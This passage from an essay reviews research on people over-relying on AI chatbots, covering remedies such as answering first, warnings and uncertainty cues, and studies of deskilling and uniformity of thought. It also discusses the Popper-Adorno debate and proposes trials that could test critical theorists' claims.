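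Later experiments paid ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one. When a reminder of this appeared with every question, people consulted the AI less, and those with access to it declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 2%. People without the AI declined 41% under the same rules. Based on these figures, people with the AI lost about six cents per question on average, and people without it lost about half a cent. Low stakes therefore explain some of the deference, but most of it remained at stakes of ten cents, and nobody has tested stakes as large as a month's rent.

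Another explanation is that people reasonably trusted a tool that is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues reject this because their AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Whether it was sensible to trust the AI depended on their past experience of chatbots, and when the researchers tried the same questions on leading models, those models often got all but the hardest one right. Shaw and Nave's participants also had little chance to learn that their assistant was unreliable. Even in the group that received feedback, the typical participant would have opened the chat and found a wrong answer only once or twice.

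The puzzles may also have inflated the results. Shaw and Nave's assistant always made the mistake people were already inclined to make, so its advice seemed to confirm their first thought. Having it say the ball costs thirty cents would be a better test of whether people accept anything it tells them. This can't be the whole explanation, because people also deferred on the film questions, which had no tempting wrong answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) also cites an experiment in which people researching purchases with an AI search tool tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where it was often wrong.

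For these reasons, "surrender" seems too strong a word for most of what the experiments measured. Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender isn't inherently irrational and that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

### When deference is rational

Suppose a chatbot answers a certain kind of question correctly with probability *p*, and a user working alone would be right with probability *q*. Checking means working out the answer herself, which takes effort *c*, and acting on a wrong answer does her harm *L*.

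The value of checking depends on what she can do if the two answers conflict. If the question is about a half-remembered detail from a film, she may know only which of them is more often right. If *p* is higher than *q*, she should then side with the chatbot every time, so working out her own answer wastes effort. If *q* is higher, using her own answer saves her (*q* − *p*)*L* on average, so she should work it out only if that saving is more than *c*.

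With the bat and ball she can do better, because she can add up the prices and see which answer works. Assume that whenever she solves the problem she recognises the chatbot's mistake, and that she never rejects a right answer. Checking then catches a share *q* of the chatbot's errors and saves *q*(1 − *p*)*L* on average. Accepting the answer unchecked is rational when

*q*(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *c*/(*qL*).

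Suppose the traveller has a 50% chance of working out the battery rule from what she knows, trying takes three minutes, and a mistake would lose her 60 minutes. The threshold is then 1 − 3/(0.5 × 60), or 90%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 such questions as the chatbot improves, if she checks only when it is worth her time.

| Chatbot accuracy | Wrong answers | Minutes saved per check | Does she check? | Wrong answers she acts on |
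|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 6.0 | Yes | 100 |
| 89% | 110 | 3.3 | Yes | 55 |
| 91% | 90 | 2.7 | No | 90 |
| 98% | 20 | 0.6 | No | 20 |

When the chatbot's accuracy rises from 89% to 91%, the user acts on more wrong answers because she stops checking. Her choice is still reasonable, because she loses less time overall: 5.4 minutes per question instead of 6.3, counting both checking and mistakes. But not checking becomes a problem when the person who saves the time isn't the one harmed by the mistake. A busy doctor who stops checking saves three minutes, but any harm falls on the patient. If a mistake does as much harm as losing 100 hours, checking is worthwhile until accuracy reaches 99.9%, so most answers are still worth checking.

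Users may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rare for other reasons. Someone who has read two hundred correct answers in a row doesn't look very hard at the next one. Automation researchers call this complacency, and the formula leaves it out because *q* is held constant. The remaining errors may also be on harder questions, where users are less likely to spot them. Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues tested this, because their assistants were wrong at least half the time. Testing it would require an assistant that is right 98% of the time and a great many trials.

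The relevant *p* is also the accuracy on the question being asked. A chatbot might be right 98% of the time overall but much less often about airline rules, and the traveller can hardly tell the difference from its tone.

### Signs of over-reliance during a chat

If people's behaviour showed when they were over-relying on AI, software could intervene only when needed. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 77 people for such signs as they worked with a GPT-4 chatbot. Participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and told it to stand by them. They recorded every click, scroll and keystroke, and scored participants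 on how far the errors affected their final work.

Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, and five patterns distinguished the high scorers (those who over-relied most) from the low scorers:

- **Copying and pasting.** High scorers pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Low scorers pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
- **Reading the task first.** Only low scorers reliably began by reading through the instructions or the article.
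- **Going back to the chatbot.** In the ranking task, high scorers switched between windows three or four times in ten seconds, looking up each item. Low scorers read the chatbot's answer once and then ranked the items themselves.
- **Rough or fine editing.** High scorers scrolled quickly to an obvious spot and moved large blocks of text. Low scorers changed individual words.
- **Hesitating, then asking the chatbot.** Some high scorers paused for a long time and then typed a follow-up question.

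Only nine people showed the last pattern. They doubted the chatbot's answer, but raised their doubts with the same chatbot that had made the mistake. One participant discussed a disagreement with the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". These people over-relied on the chatbot but did not surrender in Shaw and Nave's sense, because they did examine its answer.

The link with copying is partly built into the measure, because anyone who pastes a paragraph containing a planted error also pastes the error. Liu and colleagues found 154 groups of activity and kept the 54 whose scores held up in a second set of data, though some of these could have passed by chance. They acknowledge that the time limit, low motivation or inexperience could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a detector.

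### Answering first and forced delay

The standard remedy is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Designers call features that do this "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice by having people make a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for the recommendation, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) that people tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

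In Dolan's article, Shaw similarly advises users to form their own answer before using AI to challenge it. This is sensible when the skill or the decision matters, but it loses most of the time the AI would have saved. It also doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The designs worked worst for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who probably need the help most.

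The kind of thinking a design prompts also matters. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before they saw or judged the result. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work feel harder. Questions about what would happen if a step changed reduced it less, and asking both kinds did not help further. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

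Delaying an AI's answer gives people time to think, but doesn't by itself prompt them to. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) asked people about slow replies from a chatbot. Of the 140 responses, 45% described little or no effect, and only 3.6% described using the time to reflect or plan. Another 31% took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking, which could make a wrong answer more convincing. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found no such effect in votes on a French government website where visitors choose the better of two chatbots' answers. Answers that took unusually long for their length did not win detectably more often, but the votes did not test whether people noticed errors.

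In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), the designers tried hiding each reply until a waiting period had passed. They left this out of their final six designs because they wanted obstacles that direct people's attention to the task or the answer, and they thought long delays were better suited to helping people stop using something.

### Warnings and uncertainty cues

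Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three lighter remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had made good or bad at random, and answered again. One group saw plain advice. The others saw one of these versions:

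- a disclaimer under every answer, reminding them to verify it
- red or pink highlighting on words that the model had been unsure of
- the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out

Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer, so agreement by coincidence doesn't affect the results. For the jars, advice was "good" if it was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate, and people followed it if they moved more than halfway towards it.

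| Version | Logic: good / bad advice followed | Discrimination | Jars: good / bad advice followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% / 56% | 10 points | 80% / 61% | 19 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% / 44% | 27 points | 74% / 53% | 21 points |
| Highlighting | 52% / 38% | 14 points | 80% / 58% | 22 points |
| No final answer | 58% / 37% | 21 points | 45% / 45% | 0 points |

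All three remedies reduced how much bad advice people followed on both tasks, but the scores for discriminating between good and bad advice were less encouraging. On the logic questions, highlighting cut the use of good advice by 14 points and of bad advice by 18, so it mostly made people rely less on any advice. Leaving out the final answer seemed to help on the logic questions but eliminated discrimination on the jar task, where many people apparently decided that the arithmetic wasn't worth the effort.

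The disclaimer did best on the logic questions, even though it was the same under every answer and so gave no clue about which ones were wrong. It can only have worked by prompting people to check. The result is fragile because the improvement was barely significant (p = 0.04) in one of a dozen such comparisons. None of the remedies clearly improved the accuracy of people's final answers. Bo and colleagues expect that people would learn to ignore a permanent disclaimer, as hospital staff learn to ignore frequent false alarms.

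Uncertainty cues should work better because they can differ from one answer to the next, but their usefulness depends on how well they track the model's mistakes. The highlighting marked words to which the model had given a low probability. If the probability is split between "big" and "large", the chosen word is highlighted even though either would give the same answer. Nothing is highlighted in a wrong answer if the model gave every word a high probability.

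Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the AI's advice, so it can't show how much answering first helped. Answering first evidently wasn't enough to prevent deference, because people given plain advice still gave up their own answer for bad advice 56% of the time on the logic questions. On those questions, people also gained more confidence after choosing wrongly between their own answer and the AI's than after choosing correctly.

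### Feedback outside the laboratory

The 27-point gain in Shaw and Nave's third experiment is larger than any in Bo and colleagues' table, and participants also used good advice more. However, feedback is hard to provide in ordinary use, because a system that could identify its wrong answers could correct them instead.

Airports have a workaround for this problem with baggage screeners, who also have to spot something rare. Software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. A hospital or law firm could do the same for staff who review AI drafts, by planting known errors and removing any that the reviewer missed before anyone acts on the draft. The reviewers would get regular feedback however good the model became, and the employer would learn their false acceptance rate. It would be harder to justify planting errors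 in the traveller's chatbot, because nobody would remove the ones she missed before she acted on the answer.

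## Testing the claims that AI use weakens skill and narrows thought

Most experiments on deference to AI last less than an hour, while critical theorists make claims about what technology does to people over years and to whole societies. Before looking for longer-term evidence, it helps to ask whether any evidence could count against these theories.

### Popper, Adorno and theories that forbid nothing

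The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he used Alfred Adler's psychology as an example of a theory that doesn't. He described one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory can explain both by feelings of inferiority, because the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Since the theory fits any behaviour, finding cases that fit it provides very little evidence that it is true.

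A critic could bring the same charge against the theory of the culture industry. If the traveller follows a chatbot's suggestions until ten to eleven, her behaviour fits the theory because the industry has trained her to comply. If she sees through the suggestions and follows them anyway, Adorno and Horkheimer expected that too. Even deleting the app and going camping would fit. In his late essay *Free Time*, Adorno describes camping as a protest against the tedium of middle-class life, which an industry then took over and sold back to people as tents and equipment. If both compliance and resistance count as signs of domination, it is hard to say how a free person would behave.

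Popper and Adorno debated method at a 1961 conference of the German Sociological Association in Tübingen. *The Positivist Dispute in German Sociology* (Adorno, Albert and colleagues, 1976) includes the papers. Popper argued that the social sciences, like the natural sciences, should propose solutions to problems and then try to refute them. He considered a proposal unscientific if it wasn't open to pertinent criticism, though perhaps only for the time being.

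Adorno agreed with a surprising amount of this, including Popper's attack on the idea that science starts by collecting data. But he thought that some truths about how society works contradict appearances so strongly that appearances can't refute them. He also doubted that any experiment could show how each social phenomenon depends on society as a whole, because no experiment can include all of society.

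His best argument concerns surveys. If researchers ask people whether they prefer "classical" or "popular" music, the answers may be accurate, since people do listen in those categories. But the survey makes the division look natural, whereas a critic wants to know where it came from and how it affects people's experience of music. A survey that asks users how "helpful" a chatbot was has the same limitation, because it assumes that help is what they should want from it.

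A possible reply, then, to the charge that the theory rules nothing out is that it is a critique of a whole society and was never meant to predict what individuals will do. Some recent readers go further, such as Plamen Andreev in *Dialectic of Enlightenment at 80* (Freyenhagen, Goehr and colleagues, 2025). Andreev takes up the original book's line that only exaggeration is true, and reads its overstatements as a way to make readers experience something about society that a measured description would miss.

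The reply works for part of the theory, because no laboratory result could refute the judgement that a society wastes its members' freedom. But Adorno and Horkheimer also say what films do to audiences, and Stiegler says what machines do to people's knowledge. These are claims about cause and effect, so they need evidence even if the theory is called a critique. Adorno seems to have accepted this, since he called forecasts "not completely sufficient" for a theory of society rather than irrelevant to it.

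Commentators disagree about how much the debate achieved. Robert D'Amico, quoted on the publisher's blog TELOSscope, calls it a "misfire", while *The Critique of Social Reason in the Popper-Adorno Debate* (2023) finds two opposed programmes of social research in the original papers.

#### A royal wedding

Adorno gives an example of a narrower claim that failed. His institute in Frankfurt studied how Germans reacted to the wedding of Princess Beatrix of the Netherlands and the German diplomat Claus von Amsberg, which television and the illustrated weeklies covered heavily. The researchers expected the public to take the event as seriously as the media did. Viewers enjoyed it as a unique occasion, but many of them were thoroughly realistic when interviewers asked about its political significance. Adorno admitted that the expectation had been too simple and called the study a textbook example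 of how research can correct critical theory.

The test was modest, since the institute had put off the full analysis and Adorno gave no figures. He also kept the larger theory, saying the result agreed with its prediction that a society full of contradictions can't fully absorb people's minds. This is less evasive than it sounds, because scientists also give up a particular hypothesis long before the framework it came from. For AI, the equivalent is testing the predictions one at a time, without expecting any single result to disprove the theory behind them.

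### Doctors working without their AI

Testing Stiegler's prediction about skill requires comparing users' unaided performance with their own earlier results and with the results of similar people who never used the system. Stiegler rarely argued this precisely. Hutnyk, in *Proletarianisation*, complains that Stiegler moves from figures on televisions in English children's bedrooms to a "global attention deficit disorder". Measuring a single skill in the same way before and after people use the system is a much better test.

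Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) made the first of the two comparisons in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how the same 19 doctors performed without it.

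| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. This decline could matter a great deal to patients, because doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancers.

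The right-hand column shows that doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had before AI was introduced. This is odd, because Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points. The researchers take this as a sign that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse at finding adenomas. Something else may instead have lowered detection in both later groups.

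Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 could explain the fall in detection. Clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 in about the same length of time. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers mention the suspension as a possible confounder, and they had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. They also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, which would have shown whether detection fell anyway.

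Even if the AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to spot an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. That would be a change in effort, which might disappear a few weeks after the AI was removed.

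A larger study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a Japanese hospital for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. They compared 4,712 matched patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. The study ran longer than the Polish one and was less exposed to a sudden change in patients, but it covered a single hospital, and three years of ordinary improvement could hide a small loss. It also lacked a group of doctors who never used AI, so neither study allows Stiegler's second comparison.

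### Learning with AI and being tested without it

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, is the most famous study of AI and lost ability, and one of the smallest. Its 54 participants wrote short essays in three sessions while caps recorded their brain activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine, and 18 used neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups.

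Forgetting a sentence that ChatGPT wrote isn't a loss of skill. The fourth session came closer to testing for a loss of skill, because people who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it. Their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people used to writing unaided. But only nine people made this switch, and they were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had practised three times. Weaker connectivity also doesn't show that they wrote worse.

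By a standard rule of thumb, researchers need about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. With nine in each group, they have that chance only if the effect is at least 1.3 standard deviations, which is larger than almost any effect in education.

#### Fractions with and without GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger experiments. In the first, 354 Americans worked on 12 fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

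Much of that gap may be an artefact. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed to solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but a participant with GPT-5 could pass this test without being able to do fractions. Exclusions, including a few for inattention, removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. The researchers noticed this and repeated the experiment with a test of ability before anyone got the AI. Among the 585 people they kept, the AI group solved 71% and the control group 77%. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

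They then looked at how people had used the AI.

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Problems solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| Control group | – | 77% |

Part of the difference in scores probably reflects who chose to use the AI in each way, so the results don't prove that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is safe. People who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than the control group, though neither had any help. They must have been better or keener to begin with, even though the easy first test showed no significant difference. By the same logic, those who asked for answers would probably have done slightly worse than average anyway. If the whole 6-point gap came from the 61% who asked for answers, the AI lowered their scores by about 10 points, a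 little less than the 12 points that separate them from the control group.

This is good evidence that ten minutes of ready answers can make people do less straight afterwards, but weaker evidence that it erodes their skill. The control group had practised on 12 problems and seen the solution whenever they made a mistake, so much of the difference may come from practice that the AI group missed. Participants also earned nothing for right answers, and people who had just lost the AI's help may not have felt like trying.

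Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and those who reasoned more for themselves improved more. People's results with AI also overestimated how well they would do without it, which should concern employers who hire on the strength of AI-assisted work. Again, people chose whether to ask for help, so those who asked may have differed from those who didn't. But the study also varied the cost of asking, and people asked more when it was lower. Comparing everyone offered low-cost help with everyone offered high-cost help would avoid this self-selection.

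#### When skill improves

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments that randomly assigned people to receive different kinds of AI help or none. The results in the table come from Bastani and colleagues (2025), Shen and Tamkin (2026), Barcaui (2025), Contractor and Reyes (2026), and Kumar and colleagues (2026).

| Experiment | Participants and help | Result on a later test |
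|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 school students, split between a GPT-4 maths tutor, a version that gave hints and no AI | 17% lower with the plain tutor, no detectable difference with hints |
| Shen and Tamkin | Software engineers learning a new code library with AI | 17% lower |
| Barcaui | 120 students, some with unrestricted use of a chatbot | 11 points lower after 45 days |
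| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people, some with an AI assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Kumar and colleagues | 968 people practising empathic communication, with AI feedback | 0.98 standard deviations higher |

The plain tutor raised the school students' practice scores by 48% while they had access to it, so a teacher who looked only at practice would have thought it was working very well. Shen and Tamkin's engineers, however, saved no significant amount of time by using AI.

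In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. In Kumar and colleagues' study, participants did all the talking and the AI only commented on it. These results suggest that people learn when they do the thinking and the AI helps them. Fan finds this plausible but not established, because experimenters have randomised what the AI offers but never how much thinking people do. Reflective prompts alone can also leave beginners stuck. Fan describes a semester-long trial of 329 students in which those who got direct feedback had almost three times the odds of revising their work.

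All this fits Stiegler's view that the same technology can teach or stupefy. But if every loss counts as AI replacing a skill, and every gain as AI supporting one, the theory will fit any result, just as Adler's fitted both men by the water. Researchers can avoid this by classifying the uses before they see any test scores. They can easily distinguish AI that writes the answer from AI that comments on the learner's answer.

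None of these results shows how skill is changing across a population. Fan points out that the companies' usage data cover millions of conversations without testing what users can do alone, and that the experiments that do test this have at most about a thousand participants. The closest to combining scale with testing are data from an adaptive-learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions. After ChatGPT appeared, students there spent less time on problems that AI could solve, and their scores rose in unsupervised work but fell in supervised tests.

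### Do AI users write and think more alike?

Researchers usually measure uniformity by turning each text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts, with lists *a* and *b*, is then the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Averaging over all pairs of texts shows how alike a group's writing is.

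Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024) set off this research. In the experiment, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some alone and others with either one or up to five story ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative, especially those by the less creative writers. But these stories were also about a tenth more similar to one another, on the researchers' measure, than the stories written alone.

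In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He had looked more closely at where the similarity comes from. They had people write argumentative essays with a basic version of GPT-3, with a version trained on human feedback, or with neither. Only the version trained on feedback made the essays more alike, and it did so through the sentences it contributed. The parts that people wrote remained as varied as before, so the study gives no sign that their thinking had become more uniform.

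The effect can also favour one culture over another. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about everyday cultural topics, some with AI suggestions, and the Indian writers who received suggestions drifted towards American styles. Switching to a competitor's chatbot may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues found that models from different developers give very similar answers to open-ended questions.

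Ashkinaze and colleagues found evidence on the other side. In their experiment, more than 800 people in over 40 countries thought up unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing earlier ideas. When many of those earlier ideas came from AI, individual ideas were no more creative, but the whole set became more diverse. The AI's suggestions in this experiment added to a pool of human ideas, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers got ideas only from GPT-4. All of these experiments used models that are now several generations old.

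Studies of published text cover far more writing but provide less evidence about its causes. Kobak and colleagues (2025) searched some 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that suddenly became common after ChatGPT's release, such as "delves". They estimated that AI had helped to write at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. But scientists who use the same words may still be studying different things.

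#### One task and a whole society

Adorno, Nony and Alombert fear a narrower range of thought across a society, and no experiment on a single task can show that. The total variety of what people write has two parts: how much texts on the same subject differ, and how much the subjects themselves differ. In statistics, the two parts add up exactly:

total variance = average variance within subjects + variance between subjects

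Suppose that AI makes essays on any one subject more alike but also helps people to write about things they would never have attempted before. In made-up numbers:

| | Within subjects | Between subjects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| With AI | 3 | 8 | 11 |

An experimenter who sets everyone the same subject sees the fall from 4 to 3 and reports that AI makes writing uniform, even though variety across the society has gone up. The reverse could also happen if AI gave everyone a fresh answer but led them all to ask the same few questions. That would be much closer to what Marcuse meant by one-dimensional thought, and an experiment with a set subject would not detect it.

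The biased writing assistants that Jakesch, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested moved people's opinions towards the assistant's position, but this doesn't show that opinions became more alike. If an assistant moves everybody by five points in the same direction, people remain as far apart as they were. Opinions become more alike only if those furthest from the assistant's view move most. If rival companies' assistants leaned in different directions, they could drive their users apart. To test whether assistants make opinions more uniform, researchers have to report how the spread of opinion changed, as well as the average.

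### Trials that could decide

Testing whether AI use weakens skill requires a trial that lasts a year or more. Researchers could randomly assign trainees at the start of a course to an AI that gives answers, an AI that only comments on their attempts, or no AI. Everyone would take unaided tests at the start, at the end, and a month after AI access ends. Paying for correct answers in half of the tests would help separate lost ability from reduced effort.

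The trial would need 400 people in each group (16/0.2²) to detect an effect as small as the 0.2 standard deviations in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. It would need more than that because some trainees in the group without AI will use a chatbot at home. If that shrinks the difference between the groups to 60% of its true size, the trial would need almost three times as many people.

For experienced doctors, Budzyń and colleagues recommend crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without. This is efficient, but any lasting loss of skill will carry over from one period into the next. A cleaner design would be to randomise which doctors get the AI first and make the others wait.

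Researchers can properly test the claim about attention only inside a real product. Chai's experiment did so, but it measured success by messages and return visits. A better trial would add limits that users set for themselves and a version of the chatbot that picks replies by how users rate the conversation the next morning.

The effect of the profit motive is harder to isolate because existing apps differ in so many other ways. Researchers could randomly offer people the same model through a public library or through a company, but a fair test would have to run long enough for the company's incentives to change its design. OpenAI has introduced advertisements in different countries at different times, so researchers with access to the data could also check whether conversations get longer after advertisements arrive, compared with countries that don't have them yet. This comparison would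 miss any change the company made everywhere at once.

Range of thought is a property of a group, so the trial has to randomise groups. Researchers could give some schools an assistant and others none for several years, then collect pupils' writing, including work on subjects they choose themselves. The sample size would depend mainly on the number of schools, even if each supplied many essays.

With trials like these, each of the four predictions could fail.

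| Prediction | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Commercial systems hold attention against users' considered wishes | A chatbot tuned for engagement adds an hour a week, and users who can set limits keep nearly all of it |
| The look of reason wins assent without regard to truth | In a large trial, displayed reasoning raises acceptance of right answers but not of wrong ones |
| Use erodes the skill it replaces | After a year with an AI that gives answers, people do as well unaided as they did before, and as well as those who never had it |
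| Use narrows the range of thought | After several years, schools with the assistant produce as wide a range of subjects and arguments as schools without it |

Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems already produced the second result, but with only 25 people in each group. A finding of "no difference" counts against a prediction only if the trial was large enough to detect a difference that matters. Both sides could ensure this by agreeing on the smallest such difference before the trial starts.

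A follower of Marcuse could still reject the first result, on the grounds that even the wishes users hold after reflection may not be their own. Anyone who argues this should say what users would have done if their wishes had been their own.
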